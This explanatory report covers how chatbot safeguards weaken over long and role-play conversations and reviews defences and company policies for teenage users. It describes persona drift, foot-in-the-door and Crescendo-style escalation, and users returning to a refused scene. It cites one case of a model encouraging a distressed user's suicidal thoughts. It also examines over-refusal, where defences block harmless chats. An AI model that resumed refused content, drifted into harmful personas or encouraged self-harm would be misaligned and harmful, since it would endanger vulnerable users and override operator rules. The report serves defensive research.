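For nine of the ten models, the measured rate is below the calculated rate. For MiniMax-M3, the measured rate is higher, but by so little that chance could explain the difference. The whole rise could therefore be due to longer conversations giving the models more opportunities to fail.

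That doesn't prove that the risk per reply stayed the same. The calculated figures are upper limits for a model whose risk doesn't change, because failures cluster in the settings a model handles badly, and a conversation with several failures is counted only once. The total could therefore stay below the limit even if the risk grew during some conversations.

Of the unsafe seven-exchange conversations, 16.42 per cent first failed at the first reply and 83.58 per cent later, including 15.92 per cent at the sixth or seventh. Given the overall rate, about 5 per cent of all conversations failed at the first reply. Of the conversations still safe before each later reply, roughly 6 per cent failed at each of the second and third replies, 5 per cent at each of the fourth and fifth, and 3 per cent at each of the sixth and seventh. These rates should rise if safeguards steadily wear down, but the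 conversations that stay safe longest are probably those in the easiest settings, which would lower the later rates.

The figure of 83.58 per cent for failures after the first reply may be too high. Single-exchange conversations failed 9.80 per cent of the time, and the first reply in a longer conversation should fail about as often, because it answers the same kind of opening message. First-reply failures would then make up about 35 per cent of the unsafe conversations instead of 16.42 per cent. The gap may exist because the judge had to quote at least one unsafe passage, but not necessarily the earliest. Even with this correction, about two-thirds of the failures would come after the first reply, where a single-message test would miss them.

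### The same request with and without a history

To find out whether earlier conversation itself weakens a safeguard, researchers have to compare one reply given after that conversation with one reply given without it. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) made this comparison for 1,500 harmful requests in *Automating Deception*. In one condition, each request came at the end of five messages that began with harmless questions. In the other, the model received only the final message. Psychologists call the first approach foot-in-the-door. Jordan's experiment used the opposite order, with the larger request first.

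| Model | Illegal activities, no history | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, no history | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70% | 33.50% | 88.00% | 97.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.40% | 59.40% | 73.80% | 66.00% |
| GPT-5 | 28.90% | 43.90% | 78.80% | 84.60% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.60% | 24.10% | 78.80% | 68.20% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.80% | 14.40% | 71.20% | 80.80% |
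| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.10% | 1.70% | 0.60% | 1.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.30% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones. The table is therefore better evidence of how conversation history can affect a chatbot than of how today's chatbots behave.

Requests about illegal activities almost never worked on GPT-4o mini without the conversation history, but worked a third of the time with it. Extra attempts in the longer conversation can't explain this increase, because the comparison only covers answers to the same final message. The history barely changed the success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not all language models share this weakness.

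Earlier messages can also make a model more cautious. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini produced offensive content less often with the earlier messages than without them. In preliminary tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that mentioning the sensitive topic more often led to more refusals.

Every history in the study had the same number of messages, so the results show the effect of having a history but not whether that effect grows with length. The conversations also had no companion character or continuing scene. Researchers couldn't simply repeat the comparison with a request to go back to the library, because without a history there would be no library scene to return to.

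### Persona drift

A conversation can also change the character in which a model replies. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured persona drift, a model's gradual move away from its default assistant character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the models' internal numbers over the replies. They did the same for replies in the default character. Subtracting the role average from the default average gives a direction, v, calculated in the same way as the refusal direction. If h is the average of the internal numbers over one reply, then h · v is that reply's position on what the researchers call the Assistant Axis. The lower the value, the further the model has moved from its default character toward the other roles.

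Simulated users held 100 conversations with each model on each of four subjects, with up to 15 exchanges per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant when discussing coding or writing, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user. Since conversations on all four subjects could run to 15 exchanges, length alone doesn't explain the drift.

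The researchers also found that the meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. This may overstate the role of a single message, because a message also reflects the conversation that led to it. For example, a message about grief usually comes from a conversation about grief.

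A model may be able to leave a character and return to it quickly. In one example, a user had Qwen 3 32B play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from its assistant persona, and practical questions moved it back. After enough practical questions, it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

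If the account by Marks, Lindsey and Olah is right, a return request could have the opposite effect. The study offers some support for this, because requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. But the researchers didn't measure how close a model was to that persona before and after a return request.

Distance from the assistant only roughly predicts whether a model will give harmful answers. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

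The three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is a leading system. Each long conversation also started with no hidden instructions. A companion chatbot starts in character, so it may already be some distance from the default assistant persona before any drift occurs.

A companion chatbot can also drift in the sense of losing the character its operator assigned. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* that users can cause this deliberately. They gave eight models a personality through hidden instructions, then added user text that pointed to the opposite one. The models' answers to personality questionnaires shifted towards the opposite personality, and the shift grew as such text built up over several exchanges. When the researchers filled the input with unrelated text instead, the answers shifted by no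 more than about 7 per cent of the greatest possible distance, so the content of the earlier text mattered far more than its length in this experiment.

### What developers have said about long conversations

In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, Llama 3.3 70B slowly drifted away from the assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

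OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem in ChatGPT, saying that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so "degrade" must mean that the training has less influence on the replies. OpenAI did not explain the cause or publish failure rates by conversation length.

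Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it had selected as likely to cause failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. A score above 95 per cent can't rise by half, so the two announcements must use different tests or measures. The later one gives no starting rate, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

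The 2026 announcement also describes how a long conversation history can help. An earlier sign of danger may show that a model should refuse a later request that looks harmless by itself, as a request to return to an earlier scene does. But OpenAI limits this work to self-harm and harm to others, and all its figures come from its own tests.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can change course after a conversation has gone wrong. The test opens with real conversations about mental health struggles that users have shared with the company, so the model has to deal with the replies already in the transcript. A chatbot asked to return to an earlier scene is in much the same position. In separate tests of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Those figures don't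 measure whether either model became less reliable as the conversation went on.

### More chances, imitation or fading instructions?

Longer conversations fail more often, possibly because the model has more chances to fail, because it imitates compliant replies already in the transcript, or because instructions from the start lose their influence. The evidence can partly separate these explanations.

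Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail, which could explain all of the rise in the companion tests. It can't explain why GPT-4o mini complied much more often when the same request followed earlier messages, so the earlier text itself made a difference for at least some older models.

Fading instructions are a poor explanation for the companion tests, because the companion's instructions contained no safety rules. Any restraint the models showed came from their training. But fading may still matter in commercial chatbots, whose operators put rules in the hidden instructions. Lu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Li and others, a different team from the one that surveyed long exchanges, in which models drifted from an assigned persona within a few exchanges. Li's team attributed this to "attention decay", a weakening of the model's attention to the hidden instructions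 as the conversation went on.

The result with unrelated text is weaker evidence against this than it seems. In the set-up Sandhan and colleagues describe, the assigned personality was agreeable, conscientious and calm, which is probably close to how these models answer anyway, so the instruction could have faded without changing the questionnaire scores much.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model imitating its own earlier replies. In the study that compared requests with and without a conversation history, the model could see its own helpful answers to the earlier questions and might have continued in the same way. But the user's earlier messages also made the final request look more legitimate, and that alone could have raised the success rate. In the personality experiment, the user supplied the steering text, so the models weren't copying their own replies.

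Imitation is the most plausible of the three explanations for return requests, because the user points the model to the part of the transcript where it was complying. The number of chances explains little when a single return request works, though it matters if the user keeps trying. Fading probably doesn't explain why a model disregards its refusal, which is often only one message old when the user asks to go back. It could better explain why a model disregards the user's age, because some of the newspaper's testers gave their age at the outset, and by the time of the return request it could be among the oldest text in the conversation.

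## Which technical defences have been tried, and do they hold?

A filter that checks one message at a time will find nothing harmful in a request to return to an earlier scene, as the murder-mystery game showed. The request is risky because of the scene it refers to and the refusal that came before it. A defence therefore has to check more of the conversation, check the reply instead of the request, or change how the model behaves. Researchers have tried all three against other attacks, but none of the tests described below used return requests.

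Judging each message separately fails even against attacks that give a filter much more to detect than a request to return to an earlier scene. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two defences designed for single messages, PROACT and SAGE, at every turn of a conversation. The attacker was X-Teaming, a system in which several language models plan a conversation, carry it out and reword messages that don't work. On one set of harmful requests, X-Teaming succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 63.5 per cent of the time under PROACT and 86.2 per cent under SAGE. Against Llama-3-8B, it succeeded only 17.5 per cent of the time under SAGE, but SAGE also refused 99.6 per cent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

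### Scoring the whole conversation

THRD, the defence that Ma and colleagues propose, wraps around an existing model and needs no training. It prompts a language model to make three judgements. One scores the risk of the latest message from 1 to 5. Another reads the history for signs of a developing attack, such as a role-play set-up or a steady move towards a sensitive topic. The third asks whether the chatbot's last reply could help somebody do harm. THRD then calculates a score for the new turn:

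F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βE²).

R is the risk of the latest message. H is a fixed penalty if the previous turn's checks flagged the history, and E is a fixed penalty if they flagged the reply. Each is otherwise zero. The weights α and β set how much each counts. A further penalty applies if the score hasn't fallen over three turns. The chatbot replies normally at a score of 2.0 or less, replies under extra safety instructions at a score above 2.0 and up to 3.5, and refuses above 3.5.

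The term in brackets shrinks from 1 to 0 as R rises from 1 to 5. The history therefore counts most when the latest message looks harmless, which is what a defence against return requests needs. With invented values of 2 for the fixed penalty and 1 for both weights, a return request with R = 1 scores 1 if neither check raised a flag, 3 if one did and about 3.8 if both did. The same request would get a normal reply, a cautious reply or a refusal, depending on what came before it.

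X-Teaming and a second automated attack succeeded in 73 to 100 per cent of cases against the two models without a defence, and in 0.2 to 4.0 per cent with THRD. THRD relied heavily on its history check. In one test on Llama-3-8B, removing the check raised the success rate from 1.59 to 26.07 per cent.

Once THRD has refused, it also refuses every later turn without evaluating it. Removing this rule raised the success rate in the same test from 1.59 to 5.15 per cent, so attackers who could keep talking after a refusal sometimes succeeded, and the rule prevented most of those successes. This is the closest of these results to the newspaper's finding. But the rule covers only refusals that THRD itself imposes. It would not apply if a persona declined in its own words, or suggested building a snowman, while the risk score was still low.

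The effect on ordinary users is only partly known. THRD raised the share of harmless questions refused from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent on Qwen and from 16.0 to 18.8 per cent on Llama. The test used single questions, so it doesn't measure how a permanent refusal affects a long, harmless chat. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict for general-purpose chatbots. It could be even less suitable for a companion app, where every conversation contains the role-play set-up that the history check treats as a warning sign. THRD also added about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single graphics card, mostly to reread the history.

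### A guard model for companion chat

CompanionGuard judges the chatbot's answer instead of the user's request to return to an earlier scene, so it can flag a harmful reply even when the request looks innocent. Liao and colleagues built it from the failures they had collected in their tests of companion chatbots. It reads the dialogue up to and including the latest reply, and labels that reply as safe or as one of 13 kinds of harm.

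The researchers made the training examples in pairs. In each unsafe conversation, they found the first reply that the judge had quoted as unsafe. The conversation up to and including that reply became an unsafe example, and the same conversation cut off one reply earlier became a safe one. This trains the guard to detect the point where a scene becomes unsafe. The researchers used 16,846 examples to train a version of Llama Guard 3, a guard model released by Meta, and kept 857 for testing.

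Their main measure is macro-F1. For each of the 14 labels,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the examples correctly given that label, FP those wrongly given it and FN those that should have had it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the 14 results, so a rare kind of harm counts as much as a common one. CompanionGuard scored 68.31 out of 100. That was 30.95 points above gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a guard model from OpenAI, even though the researchers had given the OpenAI model their own definitions of the 13 harms.

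Macro-F1 measures how well a guard identifies the type of harm, but blocking a reply only requires detecting that it is unsafe. CompanionGuard's advantage is smaller on this simpler task. Its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe was 77.46, slightly below the scores of two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

The published scores also make it possible to work out how often each system raised a false alarm. The test set had 528 unsafe and 329 safe examples. CompanionGuard's accuracy of 73.51 per cent means 227 errors, and its F1 score then implies that it caught 390 unsafe examples. It therefore missed 138 and wrongly flagged 89 safe ones. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

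| System | Macro-F1 | Unsafe examples missed | Safe examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 68.31 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.21 | 18% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.87 | 6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.43 | 29% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 37.36 | 54% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.20 | 84% | 3% |

(All systems except CompanionGuard worked from the researchers' definitions without extra training.)

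A guard that flags 27 per cent of safe replies would be unusable in a chat app, but these examples were unusually hard. Each safe example comes from a conversation in which a simulated user was pushing for harmful replies, and it ends just before the companion complied. Some could be mislabelled if the judge didn't always quote the earliest unsafe reply. The false-alarm rate in ordinary companion chats should be much lower, but these results don't measure it.

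Llama Guard 3, by contrast, rarely flagged safe replies but missed 84 per cent of the unsafe ones. A company that added it unchanged to a companion chatbot would get little protection against harms of this kind.

CompanionGuard did less well on sexual misconduct, the category closest to the newspaper's investigation, where its F1 score was 63.64, compared with 76.19 for Claude Sonnet 5. Its macro-F1 also fell to 41.52 on AICompanionBench, a set of real companion conversations, although untrained Llama Guard 3 scored only 23.34. CompanionGuard would probably let the letter through in the mystery game, because a story about a cook who poisons a colonel is not one of its 13 harms, and a guard can enforce an operator's own rule only if somebody gives it that rule.

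### Looking for the attack inside the model

Some detectors read the model's internal reaction to a message instead of the words. One of them, GradSafe, pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The detector's score is the cosine between the new gradient and that typical direction:

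S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe).

A high score means that the text resembles known harmful prompts. The check takes place before the chatbot writes anything.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, extended GradSafe to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. They tested it on 537 human-written jailbreak conversations. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

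With groups of three messages, the detector reached an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were artificial chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. The AUC fell to 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations. The threshold that worked best on the artificial chats flagged 9 per cent of them, but it flagged 91 per cent of the real conversations.

Reading more of the conversation made the results worse on Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUC was 0.81 for single messages and 0.74 for the whole series of user messages. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to the gradients from harmless messages, which mask those from the harmful one. The single-message version caught 51 per cent of attacks when it was allowed to flag 10 per cent of real harmless conversations. On a Qwen model, every version performed close to chance, though the whole series did best.

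The detector failed against Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and gradually approaches its goal. Successful Crescendo attacks scored no higher than real harmless conversations when the detector processed single messages, and lower when it processed three at a time (AUC 0.31). Return requests also contain no harmful wording, so the detector would probably miss them too. Its input also excludes the chatbot's replies, which contain much of the scene the user wants to resume.

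Keeping the highest score is also useful because a later request about the library can't bring the score back down if the player's blunt question about the murderer has already pushed it over the threshold. The conversation stays flagged, much as THRD stays in refusal, but this also makes false alarms permanent.

### What false alarms do to long conversations

Small error rates matter more in companion chat than almost anywhere else, because the conversations go on for so long. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless turns. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 100 turns is

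1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

The filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless turn in 10,000 to interrupt only 1 per cent of such conversations. With a tenth of the false-alarm rate that CompanionGuard showed on its difficult test set, it would interrupt about 94 per cent of them.

Real errors are not independent, because a filter that misreads a horror story will probably flag it repeatedly, while a chat about gardening passes without a flag. Fewer people therefore get a false alarm than the formula gives, but those who write dark or romantic fiction get many. The average is still half a false alarm per 100 turns.

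The harm from false alarms also depends on how the filter responds to an alarm. If it blocks one reply and lets the conversation continue, the user loses 0.5 turns in 100 on average. If it refuses everything after the first alarm, as THRD does, the user loses about 21.5 turns in 100 on average, again assuming independent errors. The second rule is the best at stopping users from getting round a refusal, but it makes them lose about 43 times as many turns to false alarms.

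### Training the model to keep refusing

Training the model itself to handle long conversations avoids the delay of a separate guard. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used their attack system to generate 30,000 conversations, averaging about five turns each, aimed at 10,000 harmful goals. Where the attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They then trained two models on 14,000 of these conversations and ordinary instruction data.

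After training, X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 79.2 to 40.9 per cent, but the model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems also fell, from 70 to 63 per cent. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is less clear. The paper's text gives a fall from 80.5 to 22.6 per cent, but its results table gives 52.2 per cent after training. The table marks that figure as coming from a stronger version of the attack, with more plans and longer conversations, which probably explains the difference. A more persistent attacker therefore still succeeded about half the time.

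Training against one attack may give little protection against another. A Llama-3-8B model was trained on SafeMTData, an earlier collection of multi-turn attacks that includes ActorAttack. ActorAttack then succeeded against the model 21.4 per cent of the time, while X-Teaming succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time. A model that has learned to resist planned, escalating questions might likewise still resume a scene on request. Developers could train for this case by taking role-play conversations that contain a refusal and adding a request to return to the earlier scene, followed by a good reply. Some examples would have to show the model resuming a harmless scene, or it would learn to treat every such request as an attack.

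Companion chatbots are harder to defend because training a model to play characters can undo some of its safety training. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 versions of Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character. Before this training, the model refused 98.46 per cent of a set of harmful requests. The character-trained versions refused 74.78 per cent on average, with larger drops for more villainous characters.

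Their remedy, SaRFT, looks for the training examples that do the damage. It prompts the original model in two ways, once with the character's profile and once with the profile plus instructions to be unsafe. If the unsafe version finds an example's reply more probable than the ordinary character does,

π_unsafe(y | x) > π_role(y | x),

SaRFT treats the example as risky. Here x is the user's message and y the reply. The model still learns the character from all the examples, but on the risky ones training also penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The researchers compared this with ordinary role-play training on ten characters:

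| Model and type of request | Refused before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful requests | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, jailbreaks | 78.8% | 46.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks | 45.6% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |
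| Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks | 30.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

SaRFT recovered most of the lost refusals of plain harmful requests in Qwen and more than half in the other two models. The role-play score stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary training, but it measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference answer, not whether the character was still enjoyable to talk to. Many jailbreaks still worked, and the tests used separate requests instead of long scenes.

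Two papers try to make a model's safety decision independent of the character it plays. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) trains a model to make the same decision whichever persona surrounds the request, and reports that persona attacks succeed much less often as a result. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safe role into the model's parameters, because prompting a model with a well-behaved persona had given only limited protection in earlier work. Both approaches could help when a character's personality weakens the refusal, but they would help less when the persona is harmless and the scene causes the problem, as with the mystery host.

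Such training may also make fiction duller. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models play characters of different moral types and argues that safety training makes them less convincing as villains, who need to be deceitful, selfish or cruel. An adult who wants a frightening antagonist may therefore get a weaker one, even if the request is harmless.

### Steering the story or the character

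A chatbot could also keep to its limits by changing the plot, for example by having a character find the crucial line of a letter burned away. Tang and colleagues' Narrator Mode comes close to this. It writes extra plot, expands the character's background into an outline, and checks the finished reply against both. If the reply doesn't fit, the chatbot has to try again. With GPT-3.5, this reduced the share of replies that broke character from 48 to 36 per cent and slightly improved the story's coherence.

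Narrator Mode is not a safety defence, and Tang and colleagues didn't test it with forbidden content. A narrator whose job is to keep the story going might even be more likely to grant a request to return to an earlier scene. The final check is worth reusing, though, because all four of the researchers' measures got worse when they removed it. An operator could use the same step to check each reply against a rule such as the ban on naming the culprit.

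Lu and colleagues intervened inside the model instead, with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum for how close the model stays to its default assistant character. As before, h stands for the model's internal numbers and v for the direction that points towards the assistant, here with a length of one. If τ is the minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 7 in the assistant direction, the formula changes nothing. If the model has drifted to 2, the formula adds 3 in that direction to bring it back to 5. The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

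Capping cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the models in the study, so a 60 per cent cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 per cent.

Capping has an advantage against return requests because it acts whenever the model moves too far into a character, regardless of how the message is worded or how much attention the model gives to an old refusal. But companion chatbots are meant to play characters, and the minimum that worked best was about the assistant's own average position, so capping would pull a pirate or a ghost back towards the assistant even in a harmless story. None of the four tests measured the quality of role-play. Capping also requires access to the model's internals,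 as do the edits that restored refusals in the safety-relay experiment, so a company that rents its model from another developer can't normally add it.

### Ending the conversation or removing the scene

The simplest way for a company to stop a user from returning to a scene is to remove it, either by ending the conversation after a refusal or by deleting part of the transcript before the model reads it again. The studies above don't compare these options, but the way a chatbot builds its replies suggests how they would differ.

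Deleting only the forbidden request and the refusal would be a mistake, because the scene would stay in the transcript without the best evidence that something had gone wrong. The company would be rewinding the scene for the user. In the mystery game, the host would be back in the library holding the letter, with no record of the player's question.

Deleting the scene and keeping the refusal makes more sense. If the player then asked to go back to the library, the model would have no half-read letter to continue. The player could describe the scene again, but only in a new message, which a filter could check. But the company would have to decide where the unsafe scene began, which is difficult when a romance has developed over hours.

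Ending the conversation removes all the earlier context, so the user can't ask to return to a scene in it. But the user can still start a new conversation and rebuild the scene. Losing everything is also a severe penalty for someone who has talked to the same companion for months, and the filter may have been wrong. A company could soften this by letting the companion keep harmless memories, as long as they don't bring back the scene.

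Anthropic has deployed part of this defence for Claude by telling programmers to reset the context after one of its filters stops a reply. If an application ignores that advice, a request to return to the earlier scene should trigger the same filter again. Rephrasing the turn that triggered the filter makes the chatbot usable again but could leave the scene in place. The advice is for applications in general and doesn't cover companion chatbots whose users may want to resume a story.

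Meta also has filters, but Common Sense Media found gaps in them in August 2025. The experiments with THRD, CompanionGuard, SaRFT and capping all ran in research settings, so they don't show which methods companies use with their customers.

### A record kept outside the story

A more selective option is to let the scene resume but keep applying the reason for the refusal. This is a design argument, and none of these studies tested it.

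In the mystery game, the program that runs the chatbot would write a short record after the refusal at turn 4, noting that the player had asked for the culprit's name, that the operator forbids revealing it in any form, and that clues and other scenes are still allowed. The program would store this record outside the transcript, where the player can't edit it and it can't drop out when the conversation gets too long. Before each later reply, the program would give the record to the model as an instruction from the operator. A guard model would then check the draft reply against the record.

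At turn 5 the player asks to go back to the library. The request doesn't break the rule, so the model can write the scene. If the colonel's letter accuses the cook in the model's draft, the guard rejects the draft and the model has to write another, perhaps one in which the letter's crucial line has been burned away.

| What the program does after the refusal | What happens when the player asks to go back | Effect on the game |
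|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The host may read out the whole letter | The story continues, but the secret may come out |
| Refuses every later turn | The program refuses without reading the request | The game is over |
| Deletes the library scene | The model has to invent a new scene | The player loses part of the story |
| Keeps a record and checks each reply | The host reads a letter that doesn't name the culprit | The story continues and the secret is safe, if the guard works |

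A record supplied by the operator would have the operator's authority under OpenAI's ranking, while a refusal in the transcript has none. The hidden instructions already contained the ban, and the model in the example broke it anyway. But the record would also state that the player has been trying to learn the name, so the guard would know exactly what to look for.

The record's wording would matter a great deal. If it only barred the host from answering a direct question about the murderer, the letter would still be allowed. If it banned the library, it would spoil a harmless scene. For a user who had said they were 14, the record should be that the user is a minor, so no romantic scene may resume. If it covered only the last message, the restriction would not carry over to new scenes.

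Checking only after a refusal would also reduce false alarms. As an invented example, suppose one harmless conversation in 20 contains a mistaken refusal, with 20 turns still to come, and the guard again errs on 0.5 per cent of turns. About 10 per cent of those conversations would then have a false alarm, which is roughly 0.5 per cent of all harmless conversations instead of 39 per cent. The guard would not catch scenes that the chatbot had never refused, such as some of those in the newspaper's tests. But unlike other attacks, a return request always follows a refusal, so the guard can start checking at that point.

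An adult whose love scene the model misread should be able to have the record corrected. The correction should not depend on what the user tells the character, because a user could then talk the persona out of the record as easily as out of the refusal. A program could let an entry about a plot secret expire when the game ends, but an entry about a user's age should last until the company has better evidence than another message from the user.

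## What happens when companies remove role-play for some users?

A company can prevent a role-play scene from starting, whereas filters, guard models and safety training all deal with a scene that already exists. If a teenager can't begin a romance with a chatbot, the transcript contains no romantic scene to return to, and it hardly matters how well the model keeps to its refusals. Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI have each tried a version of this for users under 18. Each version works only if the company knows, or correctly guesses, which users are under 18.

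### Meta's restrictions on teenagers

Meta decided on its first restriction before The Wall Street Journal published its findings. According to the newspaper, Zuckerberg agreed in late 2024, after a long campaign by staff, to keep accounts registered to teenagers away from chatbots made by other users. Three days after the newspaper's report, 404 Media found this block in operation (*Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*). Accounts whose birth dates put the user under 18 got an error message instead of AI Studio, where people create and find these chatbots. Adult accounts could still open it.

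Meta AI itself stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. The version Meta had made for registered teenagers, which stopped at kissing, removed only part of the role-play. A teenager could still start a romantic scene and ask to return to it after a refusal, so the model had to stop at the same point every time.

In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that Meta would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. Parents could also block particular characters, but they could not turn off Meta AI (Fortune, 2025). Such controls help only if parents use them, and many parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told a US Senate committee that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, while only 37 per cent of parents knew that theirs did.

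Meta went further in January 2026, before the new controls were ready, and closed its AI characters to teenagers. The closure also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology flagged as suspected teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. Meta called the worldwide closure a pause and said it was working on characters for teenagers that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo (2026), *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*), which would leave little room for romantic role-play.

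Meta is not known to have announced that the characters have returned for teenagers. Teenagers can still use Meta AI, which Meta says it designed with the film ratings for ages 13 and over in mind. Parents who supervise an account can see what their child asked Meta AI about in the past week, sorted into categories such as school, entertainment and writing, but not the conversations themselves (Infobae's *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos* (2026)). A parent who saw "writing" could not tell whether the child had used Meta AI to draft an essay or to resume a love story.

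### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat

Character.AI, a service where people chat with user-created characters, first tried to block sexual content while still allowing the conversations. It introduced changes for that purpose in October 2024, on the day the family of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, it decided to ban minors from open-ended chat. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the ban would take effect by 25 November 2025, along with a new system for checking ages.

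The company's reason went beyond sexual content. It said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the danger lies in a teenager's attachment to a character, it would remain even if the model refused every sexual request and never reversed a refusal.

About 10 per cent of Character.AI's 20 million users, or 2 million people, were under 18. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that they can still create videos, stories and streams with characters despite the ban on open-ended chat. The company introduced "Stories", a guided form of interactive fiction, in the week the ban took effect, according to *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*.

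Minors can still read their old chats (EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*), so the earlier scene still exists, but they can't ask the character to continue it. This is much harder to get around than a refusal because it doesn't depend on how much each message influences the model's reply.

The age check is the weak point. While Character.AI phased out the chats for minors, it estimated users' ages from the kinds of characters they chose. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported early questions about how the company would verify age. Guidance from Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users can easily enter a false date of birth, but it describes the ban as still in preparation, so it can't show how well the later checks work. No known published test has measured how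 many minors still get into the chats.

### What OpenAI promised teenagers' parents

OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but told the model not to role-play with them. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a mode for users aged 13 to 17 that also rules out romantic language and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, stated the rule most broadly when she said "The model should not role-play with a teen" in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (KJZZ), a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

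OpenAI's written rule is narrower than Jonas's version. The under-18 section of its Model Spec bars first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic or explicit. A teenager couldn't play the murder-mystery game at all under Jonas's version, but the written rule might allow it if the host kept the violence out of sight.

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of prompts, settings, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for some accounts, not a separate model, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A teenager can therefore still ask for a role-play, and the system has to refuse each time. Character.AI's ban removes the need for these refusals, so its system can't get them wrong.

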